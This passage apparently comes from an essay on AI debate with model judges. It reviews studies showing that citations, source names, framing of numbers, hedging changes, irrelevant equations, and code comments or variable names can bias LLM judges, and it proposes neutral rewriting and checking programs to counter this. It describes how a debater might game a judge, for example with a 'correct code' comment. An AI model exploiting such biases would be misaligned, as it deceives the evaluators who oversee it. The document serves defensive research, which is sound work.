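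Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical papers with the sources cited for them. They call these claims "quotations", although most are paraphrases. They estimate that 16.9% of about 32,000 quotations were wrong in some way and that 8.0% had major errors, which usually means the source didn't support the claim at all. One paper with a major error stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span, but the sources it cited never mentioned the syndrome. Another paper made a minor error by changing "42 abscesses in 40 patients" to "42 patients".

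The error rate has not improved since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas had reported a higher rate, 25.4%, ten years earlier in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015). Most of the difference arose because many of the original studies reported how many references they had checked but not how often the papers had used each one, which made the error rate look too high. After correcting for this, Baethge and Jergas got 17.0% for the older set of studies, almost the same as for the full set.

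If 8% of citations don't support their claims and the errors are independent, the chance that a speech with five citations contains at least one such error is:

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.34

Medical authors mostly make these errors by accident. A debater trained to win might make more of them on purpose, or might make fewer because an opponent is checking. Either way, a citation to a real paper is weak evidence that the paper supports the claim.

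The best remedy is to make the debater attach the passage it relies on. The program can then treat the citation as a quotation, matching it against the source and showing it in context. If nobody has access to the work, the judge should see the citation marked as unchecked. The opponent should also look for second-hand citations, in which the cited work only reports what another work found. These can hide an error, because the work shown to the judge does contain the claim. Baethge and Jergas estimate that second-hand citations make up 5.3% of the claims they studied.

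Looking up a citation can't settle how much weight the work deserves. Rao's paper may contain a valid proof about indexes held in memory, while the company keeps its index on disk. The paper may also rest on an assumption that later work has shown to be false. The opponent should argue these points, but the judge may already have formed a view from Rao's name.

### How references sway model judges

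References can influence a model's verdict. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) listed "authority bias" among the faults of model judges and tested for it by adding book citations, website references and quotations from famous people to answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) used bare labels instead. GPT-4o and a Gemini model favoured answers labelled as human-written over those labelled as model-written, and both over those of unknown origin. On a set of creative writing, swapping the human and model labels shifted verdicts by 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for Gemini. On a set of plain-language explanations, the label "expert" had a stronger effect on GPT-4o than "human".

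Asking the judge for its reasons doesn't reveal the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges' written explanations almost never mention the label, even when it systematically shifted their verdicts. A judge could favour a debater for citing a famous journal, then explain its verdict only by the quality of the argument.

Model judges also seem to reward a varied list of references. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons between pairs of answers to scientific questions. With length and other features held constant, an answer whose citations were more diverse than its rival's by one standard deviation, a typical amount, was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win when human researchers judged and 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely when four open models did. The humans, unlike the models, could look up the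 sources. They also preferred fewer citations overall. These are correlations, so diverse citations may partly be a sign of better answers, but a debater in training would learn to exploit the pattern either way.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) uses a dataset called *AuthorityBench*, which pairs true and false claims with real and invented references in about 220,000 prompts. Averaged over true and false claims, adding any reference raised the error rate of all seven models tested. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented reference accompanied a true claim. Real references also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models.

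An invented reference next to a true claim may make a model doubt the claim, so a careless citation could hurt an honest debater. When the claim was false, invented references made three models less likely to err and three others more likely. Khurana and colleagues used a smaller model to grade the answers and gave it details of the citation, so the grader may have marked some factually correct answers wrong because they accepted a fake source. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

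In that experiment, an invented paper in an obscure journal had about as much effect as one in *Nature*. Other recent experiments have found large effects from the source's name alone. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models choose between pairs of search results that met the same requirements, then swapped the websites shown as their sources. In searches for scientific papers, models chose the same paper 9 to 21 points more often when it appeared to come from a site they preferred.

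The results probably differ because the tasks differ. Khurana and colleagues asked models about one claim at a time, and the journal's rank adds little when a model can already answer correctly. Song and colleagues made models choose between two similar items, where the name may be the easiest difference to spot. Their result is the better guide to debate, because a judge also has to choose between two sides and usually knows less about the question than the debaters do.

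### Neutral labels instead of names

One response is to have the program replace "Rao (2024)" with "Source A" before the judge reads the speech. The opponent and the checking program keep the full reference, so they can still look up the paper. Replacing the name is more promising than telling the judge to ignore it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that when models chose between news articles, an instruction not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their bias and sometimes increased it. Hiding or swapping the outlets' names changed the choices substantially.

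Labels can't remove the whole effect. In Song and colleagues' experiment, hiding the source weakened models' preferences without eliminating them, though some of what remained may reflect real differences between the items. A citation labelled "Source A" is still a citation, and Khurana and colleagues found that the mere presence of one can mislead a model. The format mattered somewhat. Opening a sentence with "According to" and the source was usually among the riskiest ways to cite, while giving only an author and year was the safest in six of the seven models. A house style could therefore put the claim first and the label after it.

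A judge may also recognise a work after its author's name is removed. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review ten recent papers under made-up authors. It gave identical papers lower quality scores when the listed authors appeared to work at less prestigious universities, which is a good reason to hide affiliations. But before the experiment, the model correctly named who wrote six of the ten papers from manuscripts with the names removed, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. A neutral rewriter can't alter a quotation, so a judge can still recognise who wrote a famous sentence, however it is labelled.

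Hiding names also takes away useful information. Khan, Amani and colleagues attached different journal names to papers with equivalent content. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. This is sensible, since a medical journal's reviewers know more about medicine. Baethge and Jergas found a weak tendency for journals with more citations per article to contain fewer misrepresented sources. A reader who knows the field can learn something from a journal's name, though much less than from the relevant passage.

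The label could give the useful information in plain words, such as "Source A, a peer-reviewed paper on database indexes, containing a proof". The program should take these facts from a database, not from the debater. Even a publication year needs care, because both studies of hidden shortcuts found that judges favour an answer simply for being labelled 2025 instead of 1950. The year matters if the software has changed since the paper appeared, but it matters much less for a proof, so the program could leave it out there unless a debater argues that it is relevant.

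Giving a work the same label throughout also makes repeated citations visible. If a debater cites one blog post in four places under slightly different descriptions, the judge may take it for four sources. Calling it "Source C" each time shows that it is a single source, although the repetition may still sway the judge. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for a more credible one.

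Seeing the passage itself probably helps a judge more than any label. In a shopping task, Song and colleagues found that models relied on a retailer's reputation when a product's price was missing. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference for the favoured retailer by 3 to 28 points in all five models. Telling the models that the source had no bearing on price changed almost nothing. Similarly, a judge who can read what Rao proved, and under which assumptions, has less need to guess from Rao's name.

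Anyone who adopts neutral labels should test them on the judge they plan to use, because the effects vary widely between models. A better test than reading the judge's explanations, which won't help with this, is to give it three versions of each debate (with the real names, with the names swapped between the two sides, and with neutral labels) and count how many verdicts change.

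## Exact figures

Unlike a quotation, a figure can be written correctly in many ways. The new index in the invented speech answered in 0.84 s, which is also 840 ms or 0.014 minutes. A neutral rewriter could put both sides' figures into a standard form. Debaters can also choose whichever true form makes their case look strongest, and experiments show that this choice can change the decisions of people and of models.

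### Copying, converting and restating

Copying a figure keeps every character the same. Converting it changes the form but not the value, as when 0.84 s becomes 840 ms. Restating it, for example as "under one second", changes the claim. That phrase is also true of 0.05 s, so the judge can no longer work out the 60% cut. "Nearly a second" is just as true but makes the same index sound slow.

The rewriter should never restate a figure, even by replacing a number with a word, because a program can copy figures perfectly and check conversions. In *Words or Numbers?* (2025), people priced a lottery after reading its odds either as a number, such as 99%, or as a phrase, such as "virtually certain". At high odds, their prices varied more when they had read the phrase. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports that people who read about risks only in words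 gave higher and less accurate estimates of them than people who also saw the numbers. Model judges may have similar trouble, since *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* found that language models interpret such phrases inconsistently.

### Comparing value, unit and precision

The significant digits of a figure show how precisely it is known. The figure 0.84 s has two, because the leading zero only places the decimal point, while 2.10 s has three, because the final zero shows that the measurement was precise to a hundredth of a second. By the usual convention, 0.84 s stands for anything from 0.835 to 0.845 s.

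To compare a figure before and after rewriting, a program can reduce each version to three items:

1. the value in a basic unit, such as seconds
2. the kind of quantity, such as a time, a sum of money or a percentage
3. the size of one step in the last significant digit, in the same basic unit

The conversion passes only if all three match. "0.84 ms" has the wrong value, and "0.840 s" has the wrong precision because its last digit represents thousandths of a second instead of hundredths.

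Whole numbers that end in zeros need a convention, since nobody can tell from "2,100 ms" whether the last two zeros were measured or are padding. If the program treats such zeros as padding, it will accept 840 ms as a version of 0.84 s but reject 2,100 ms as a version of 2.10 s, and the judge will have to compare 840 ms with 2.10 s. The program should therefore convert all the figures in a comparison or none, and when there are only two figures and they share a unit, it has no reason to convert either.

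Percentages need particular care. A rise from 4% to 6% is a rise of 2 percentage points, or of 50%. Shortening "2 percentage points" to "2%" changes the claim to a rise from 4% to 4.08%.

A rewrite has to keep both ends of a range. One scenario in the experiment in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) offers a choice between saving $200,000 of a $600,000 fund for certain and taking a 10% to 50% chance of saving all of it. The gamble saves between $60,000 and $300,000 on average, so either option could be better. If a rewriter replaced the range with its midpoint of 30%, the gamble would save $180,000 on average, and the rewrite would have settled the disputed question in favor of the certain option.

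### The words that belong to a figure

A debater might write that the new index "saves at least 1 s per query on tables of over a million rows". If the program protects only "1 s", the rewriter can drop "at least", "per query" or the condition about table size, and the comparison of protected passages will not detect the change.

*Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review of experiments, gives the example of an osteoporosis drug that cuts the risk of a hip fracture over three years from 10% to 5%. Without "over three years", a reader might take 10% for the risk in a single year or in a lifetime. The reader also needs the comparison with untreated people to tell what the drug achieved.

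One test of whether a word belongs to the figure is whether removing it would change which measurements could prove the claim wrong. A measured cut of 75% contradicts "60%" but not "at least 60%". A cut of 20% in one case is consistent with "up to 60%". "About", "on average" and "per year" pass the test too, so the program should protect them along with the number. "Only", "a mere" and "a crushing" fail it, and the rewriter can delete them. "Up to" often makes a debater's case sound better, but it has to stay because removing it would make the claim stronger.

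The comparison group is harder to protect because it may be in another part of the sentence or in the sentence before. Locking everything in between would leave the rewriter little to rewrite. Instead, the program could store a short record of what each figure measures, for which group, compared with what and over what period. A model that checks the rewritten speech for misplaced figures can then compare each sentence with these records.

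### When "may" becomes "does"

Dropping a hedge further from the number causes the same problem. If the rewriter turns "may cut the time by 60%" into "cuts the time by 60%", the figure is intact but the claim is stronger. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often language models make such changes, which they call certainty distortion.

Five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the findings as newspaper reports and the radiology sentences in simple language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each rewrite with its original, without labels showing which was which, and picked the one that expressed more certainty. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

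| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Larger models weren't reliably better. On the news task, the rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. Some of the increase comes from stock newspaper phrases such as "scientists have discovered". A house style for debates should avoid these, but the plain paraphrases show that this wouldn't solve the whole problem.

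These rates probably overstate the danger to a judge. They include slight shifts, and the 129 people who rated a sample of the pairs agreed with each other only weakly, though GPT-5.4 mini's ratings correlated better with their average opinion (0.47) than a typical individual's did (0.34). When models rewrote or summarised whole scientific abstracts, which are closer in length to a debate speech, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims, but 75% to 92% of those changes were increases, depending on the model. Belem and colleagues haven't yet validated that measurement as thoroughly.

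Telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty reduced the rate only from 50.6% to 40.1% on paraphrases of scientific findings. It also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. In a debate, that would remove the overall tendency to sound more confident, but a particular speech could still come out stronger or weaker than the debater wrote it.

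Repeated rewriting can make claims sound more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If a speech fails a check and needs another rewrite, the program should therefore send the rewriter the debater's original, not the failed version. It should also lock any "may", "suggests" or "possibly" in the same clause as a figure, treating it as one of the figure's attached words.

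### One change, several true figures

Protecting a figure and its attached words doesn't stop a debater from choosing which figure to give. If a quantity falls from b to a, the debater can report any of these:

absolute difference = b − a

relative reduction = (b − a) / b

ratio = b / a

The table applies them to the two indexes and to an invented medical risk.

| | Time to answer | Risk of a disease |
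|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.10 s | 2 in 10,000 |
| After | 0.84 s | 1 in 10,000 |
| Absolute difference | 1.26 s | 0.01 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 60% | 50% |
| Ratio | 2.5 times as fast | Half the risk |

A debater in favour of the new index would choose "60%" or "2.5 times as fast", and the opponent would choose "1.26 s". The contrast is greater in the medical case, because "50%" sounds large and "0.01 percentage points" sounds negligible. A program that protects exact figures would leave all of them unchanged.

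Doctors, like patients, respond to how a risk figure is presented. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* describes a survey in which general practitioners imagined being patients. When a drug would cut their risk of dying from heart disease over ten years by 50%, 68% said they would take it. When it would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same effect, 18% said they would. The first question gives a relative figure about dying and the second gives absolute figures about surviving, so the survey can't show which difference mattered more.

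The Cochrane review of 35 studies finds that relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute one. People also perceived the relative reduction as larger, but they understood the two formats about equally well. None of the studies measured what people went on to do.

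A more recent review suggests that adding the absolute figures may not be enough. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) counted 17 findings on whether relative reductions make people more willing to act, and 14 showed that they do. The effect held whether the relative figure appeared alone or with other statistics. Relative figures can also make people less willing to recommend a treatment. In *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, the share of people recommending a drug fell by more than two thirds when they read only that it doubled the risk of breast cancer. It fell less when they saw how small the absolute risk was.

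One recent trial had less clear results. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) told 101 dentists about a gum disease that causes 4 in 100 untreated patients to lose several teeth. Treatment reduces this to 3, and treatment with antibiotics to 2. Half the dentists read these numbers, and half read the 4% starting risk with the equivalent relative reductions of 25% and 50%. Only 31% of the first group and 25% of the second could say how many patients in 100 each treatment would help. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how strongly they would recommend the antibiotics, though a trial of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

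Many dentists who saw absolute numbers wrongly answered 97 or 98. They counted every patient who kept their teeth as a success for the treatment, although the baseline they were given showed that 96 would have kept them anyway. Giving a judge the baseline therefore makes a correct reading possible but doesn't ensure it.

### Gains, losses and model judges

Debaters can also describe the same outcome as a gain or a loss. "200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will die" are equivalent, but people tend to prefer a guaranteed result after reading the first and a gamble after reading the second. Researchers have tested this effect on language models in several ways.

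*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that most closely resembles judging a debate. They wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, educational and legal decisions, each with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action. Replacing, say, "60% chance of success" with "40% chance of not succeeding" changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of cases switched between "yes" and "no".

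A debate judge usually can't answer "uncertain", so it is hard to know how many verdicts such shifts would reverse. In a close debate, a small shift could reverse the verdict.

Reasoning models may be less affected by wording, but the evidence conflicts. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models and 360 people choose between gambles with stated payoffs. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were largely unaffected by whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while conversational models were affected more than the people were. Yet in the experiment on advice, the wording changed 33% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. The most likely reason is that a model can calculate which gamble pays more on average, but no calculation settles whether a person should accept a 60% chance of a successful treatment, and most debates worth having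 are closer to the treatment question.

More information about the options can reduce the effect of wording, but not reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models without reasoning. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording when they had only a short description. Each model could then read up to four cards of extra detail, some of which described the outcomes in the opposite terms. With four cards, the gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o mini. Even the reductions are uncertain evidence that more information helps, because most of the cards counted against the risky option and so gave the models another reason to choose the safe one.

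A judge may also change its confidence without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) therefore recorded the probability that a decision model called Jev gave each option. In the original version of one task, loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by about 34 percentage points. In an edited version, the model chose the certain option all 1,000 times, whatever the wording.

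These four experiments on models concern gains and losses, so they don't show whether a model judge would overrate "50% lower" compared with "0.01 percentage points lower", as people tend to.

### Extra digits as a sign of confidence

A debater can write "0.8372 s" to sound better informed than an opponent who writes "0.84 s". According to *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, people read a precise number as a sign of confidence and are more likely to follow an adviser who gives one. *My Goal Is to Lose 2.923 kg!* explains that precise numbers also pull people's estimates towards them more strongly than round numbers do. One theory is that people adjust from a price of €5,124 in steps of €25 or €50, but from €5,100 in larger steps, so they end up further from €5,100.

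Round numbers can be persuasive too, because they are easier to process. Benda and colleagues found weak evidence that people are more willing to act on a reduction of 33.00% than on one of 33.33%. *Does it actually feel right?* describes an attempt to repeat an experiment in which rounded prices "felt right" to shoppers. It concludes that the effect is probably much smaller than first reported and recommends at least 800 participants for future studies.

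With the evidence pointing both ways, there is little reason for the rewriter to round or lengthen anyone's figures. A program can still catch precision that a debater's own figures don't support. The two times in the speech stand for 0.835 to 0.845 s and 2.095 to 2.105 s, so the true cut lies between these limits:

1 − 0.845 / 2.095 ≈ 59.7%

1 − 0.835 / 2.105 ≈ 60.3%

"A 60% cut" is therefore fair, but "a 60.00% cut" is more precise than the benchmark's measurements allow. The program could send "60.00%" back to the debater, or leave it in and show the judge the limits of the measurements. It shouldn't change the figure to "60%" without saying so, because the debater may have calculated it from more exact times than the speech gives.

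### Always showing the baseline

A house rule can counter selective figures by requiring every relative figure to appear with the two values it compares and their source. "Drug A halves the risk" would become "Drug A reduces the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, a reduction of 50%", followed by the source. According to the Cochrane review, relative values alone don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms, which supports the reasoning behind such a rule.

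The best direct evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested a similar rule for probabilities. On a smaller set of 32 scenarios and three models, switching from gain to loss wording changed 34.2% of the answers. When the prompt gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate dropped to 6.7%, about the same as when an identical prompt was repeated. Telling the models to consider both probabilities for themselves reduced it only to 22.8%, so changing the text again worked better than warning the judge.

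That result only partly carries over to relative reductions. The program gets the chance of failure by subtracting the chance of success from 100%, so it adds no new fact. (This works only when the two outcomes cover every case. If 60% of patients improved, the other 40% may have stayed the same instead of getting worse.) But "halves the risk" doesn't include the starting risk, so someone has to find it. A rewriter told to supply that figure might invent it, as the small models did with patients' ages.

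Adding a correct figure can still favour one side. If a debater says only that a drug halves a risk, the opponent's best reply may be that the starting risk was 2 in 10,000. A rewriter that adds this figure makes the opponent's argument for them, and in training this would reward an opponent that hadn't noticed the omission. The rewriter would also have to choose between accurate baselines. A saving of 1.26 s seems trivial for one query, but it adds up to 350 hours of waiting a day for a company that runs a million queries daily.

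The order and grouping of absolute figures also matter. Benda and colleagues found that people worried less about a side effect when they read that it affected 3 more people in 100, on top of 10 in 100, than when they read "13 in 100" against "10 in 100", although both versions give the baseline. A house style has to apply the same version to both sides, and the one with two totals is better because it requires no calculation.

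Ordinary software should do any necessary calculations, because with the right inputs it avoids the errors a language model can make. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) tested four models on computing a statistic from published results. Three were almost exact, but DeepSeek was off by as much as 0.23, and in one case its answer was 0.12 too high when the correct value was 1.32.

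In the fairest version of the rule, the program returns any relative figure that lacks its two values, period, comparison group or source, and the debater who made the claim has to supply what is missing. If the debater can't, the judge sees the claim with a short note, such as "no starting risk given", and the opponent is free to provide the missing detail. The program adds only what follows by arithmetic from figures already in the speech, and marks it as an addition. The speech about the index already gives both times next to the 60%, so it would only have to name the benchmark they came from.

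## Equations and program code

A formula or program, like a figure, can be written in several ways without changing its meaning. T(n) = c n log n and T(m) = c m log m define the same function, and a Python program runs the same way however many blank lines it contains. A neutral rewriter could restyle some of this material if software can confirm the meaning hasn't changed. Restyling formulas gains little and can damage an argument. Restyling code is more useful, because much of a program's text exists only for people to read, and experiments show that comments and names sway model judges.

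### What software can confirm about two formulas

A bound variable in a formula can be renamed without changing the result, unless the new letter already has a meaning. For example, the sum of i² for i from 1 to n stays the same if every i becomes a k. But in the sum of i × k for i from 1 to n, k is a fixed number. If n is 3 and k is 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. Changing every i to k turns it into the sum of k × k for k from 1 to 3, which is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14.

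In the formula from the invented speech, T(n) = c n log n, the letter n is bound because the formula holds for any number of rows. T and c aren't bound, because they refer to a particular function and a particular constant, so a rewriter that renamed them would have to do so everywhere, including in the opponent's reply.

Rearranging a formula also keeps its content. Dividing both sides of T(n) = c n log n by n gives T(n)/n = c log n, which is true in the same cases. Changes of notation need more care, because one symbol can have several meanings. Mathematicians usually write "log" for the natural logarithm, while computer scientists often mean base 2. If c is 5 nanoseconds with base 2, it must become about 7.2 nanoseconds with natural logarithms to give the same running time.

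A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas by fixed rules, can check most such changes. It subtracts one version from the other and tries to reduce the difference to zero:

(n + 1)² − (n² + 2n + 1) = 0

If it gets stuck, it can substitute random numbers. A single set of numbers that gives different results proves that the formulas differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, but for polynomials the risk of error is easy to calculate. Two different polynomials in one variable, with no power higher than d, agree at no more than d values. If the program picks a value at random from S possibilities:

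chance of wrongly accepting a change ≤ d / S

With d = 10 and a million possible values, that is at most 1 in 100,000.

The system also needs the range of values each variable can take, since √(x²) equals x only when x isn't negative. Mathematicians have proved that no method can decide equality for all formulas that combine arithmetic with functions such as the sine, the exponential and the absolute value, so the system won't be able to settle some comparisons. A proof checker, which tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic, can settle some of these if someone supplies a proof.

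### Why equal formulas aren't interchangeable

Two equivalent formulas can support opposite sides of a debate. Under T(n) = cn log n, going from 1,000 rows to 2,000 multiplies the total time, T(n), by about 2.2. Under T(n)/n = c log n, the same change raises the time per row by only 10%. A debater attacking the old index would choose the total, and its defender would choose the time per row. A rewriter that put every formula into one standard form would make that choice for them.

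Converting formulas to a standard form can also delete a step of reasoning. Suppose a debater solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by writing x² − 5x + 6 = (x − 2)(x − 3), which shows that the solutions are 2 and 3. A program that expands all brackets would turn this into x² − 5x + 6 = x² − 5x + 6, which is correct but no longer shows the solutions.

Renaming a symbol in a formula can leave it undefined in the text. If the formula changes from n to m but the next sentence still says "n is the number of rows", the judge has to guess what m means.

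The safest approach is therefore to copy formulas unchanged, as the masking procedure described earlier does, and remove only decoration such as boxes, colours and oversized type. Even removing decoration requires some knowledge of mathematics, because a bold letter often means a vector.

Equivalence checks are more useful for informing the judge than for restyling. If the two debaters write the same relationship differently, the program can add a note that the formulas are equal for every n above 1, so the judge knows the dispute is about something else.

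### Does irrelevant mathematics persuade?

An equation that adds nothing to an argument may still make it more impressive. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested this on 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees. Each rated the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders, and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, giving an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols matched nothing in either abstract.

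| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the added equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The overall gain is modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The equation made no significant difference to people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. But the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100, so general familiarity with research didn't prevent it. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training give an equation the benefit of the doubt because they can't evaluate it, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. If it is right, debate judges are at risk of doing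 the same, because they usually know less than the debaters.

Evidence from advertising is weaker. In one experiment in Tal and Wansink's *Blinded with science* (2014), 57 people read about a drug, and half of them also saw the chemical formula of its active ingredient. Those who saw the formula expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours, and the others expected 3.8, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014). The sample was small, and Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* notes that journals have retracted or corrected many of Wansink's papers because of data problems.

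The attempts to repeat the study tested its charts, not its formula. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (Dragicevic and Jansen, 2017) reports four replications with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so, though the chart did seem to help people understand the drug's effect slightly. The study's entry in FORRT's database of replications, *Blinded with science*, lists only this attempt and records it as failed. No later experiment has therefore confirmed or refuted the result for the chemical formula, and Eriksson's study is better evidence that formulas persuade.

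A program could catch an equation like Eriksson's by checking that the speech defines every symbol and uses the formula in a later step. If the speech fails either check, the program can prompt the debater to explain or remove the formula. A determined debater could define the symbols and still add nothing to the argument, so the opponent would sometimes have to object.

All these experiments tested people. Researchers could test whether model judges react the same way by adding an irrelevant equation to one side of recorded debates and counting how many verdicts change. They have already run tests of this kind on code.

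### What runs and what only readers see

A program contains instructions for the computer and explanations for people, often on the same line. The computer ignores some of the explanations, but others can affect what the program does.

| Part of a program | Can it affect what the program does? |
|---|---|
| Operations, numbers and the order of steps | Yes |
| Layout | Mostly not, but indentation matters in Python |
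| Comments, which are notes to other programmers | Almost never |
| Docstrings, which are descriptions stored inside a function | Only if some code reads them |
| Names of functions and variables | Only if code elsewhere relies on them |
| Printed messages | Yes, because they are part of the output |

The checking program can keep the debater's original code for running and testing, and prepare a separate copy for the judge with less persuasive wording. Removing a comment or changing a name in the judge's copy then can't break the code that runs.

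### How comments and names sway model judges

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether programs solved a given task. They used 2,000 programs written by people in five programming languages, half of them correct. After removing all comments, they made changes that did not affect how the programs ran, such as adding a comment or replacing the variable names with random letters. The table shows how often two of the models accepted Python programs as correct.

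| Change | GPT-4o: correct programs accepted | GPT-4o: wrong programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% | 64% | 19% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92% | 49% | 83% | 35% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 85% | 39% | 63% | 19% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 80% | 29% | 53% | 13% |
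| Comment misdescribing the task | 61% | 18% | 49% | 15% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87% | 45% | 73% | 31% |

The comment "correct code" made both judges accept many more wrong programs. They also accepted more correct ones, so the comment made them more lenient but no better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. The comment implying an expert author had little effect, perhaps because it made no claim about the program itself.

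Replacing the names in a program can affect how it is judged. Random names generally made the judges more lenient, even though one would expect gibberish to make a program less convincing. When Moon and colleagues varied the length of the names for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made it slightly stricter, while longer names made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Large amounts of unused code had a similar effect. With eight functions that the program never called, the same judge accepted 53% of wrong programs, up from 37%.

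The prose around the code can also change a verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested judges that chose between a better and a worse answer to a programming task, with a short note about each answer in the prompt. Notes that favoured the better answer tended to raise accuracy, and notes that favoured the worse one lowered it. Even an irrelevant note, describing an answer as having "rich formatting and engaging trivia", lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on a set of software tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. The other two judges, small open models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, also reacted strongly to the notes. A neutral rewriter would remove such a note from the prose, but would leave it in a code comment if the rules protected comments as code.

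Misleading names can do as much damage as misleading comments. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose between the correct description of a program and the description of an unrelated one. A debate judge makes a similar choice between two accounts of the same code.

| Names in the program | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o mini |
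|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Neutral, such as `func0` and `var0` | 81% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Taken from the unrelated program | 52% | 73% | 79% | 76% |

Three of the models did as well with neutral names as with the originals, but made many more mistakes when the names pointed to the wrong description. Neutral names hurt even the weakest model much less than misleading ones did. Replacing loaded names therefore seems worthwhile when a judge has to choose between two claims about a program.

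Replacing a single function name harmed the models' summaries more than replacing a parameter or variable name, although function names appeared less often. In one example, Shen and colleagues took a function that began to calculate how far numbers lie from their average and renamed it `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it with code that counted even and odd numbers. Warning the models that names might be misleading reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

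Variable names had much less influence when the models could work out the answer from the surrounding code. In a separate test, the models had to identify what type of data a variable held, and changing its name shifted accuracy by about 3 points at most, with no consistent direction. A debater who shows the judge only one line may therefore gain more from a loaded name than one who shows the whole function.

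All the models in these two tables are old, and newer judges may read code more carefully.

### Restyling code in five steps

The program can prepare the judge's copy without using a language model to rewrite any code. This avoids the needless edits that models often make when they repair code.

1. Parse the code. This produces a syntax tree, a nested outline of the program's operations that leaves out spacing and comments.
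2. Apply a standard formatter, which lays out all code by the same fixed rules.
3. Parse the formatted code and check that its tree matches the original.
4. Remove comments and docstrings from the judge's copy, unless a debater cites one as evidence.
5. Decide which names to replace, and check that changing them back restores the original tree.

Suppose the debater in the invented speech had typed the line about sorting like this:

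```python
rows.sort( key = slow_legacy_key )   # HOPELESS on real data!!!
```

The formatter would remove the extra spaces, and the fourth step would remove the comment:

```python
rows.sort(key=slow_legacy_key)
```

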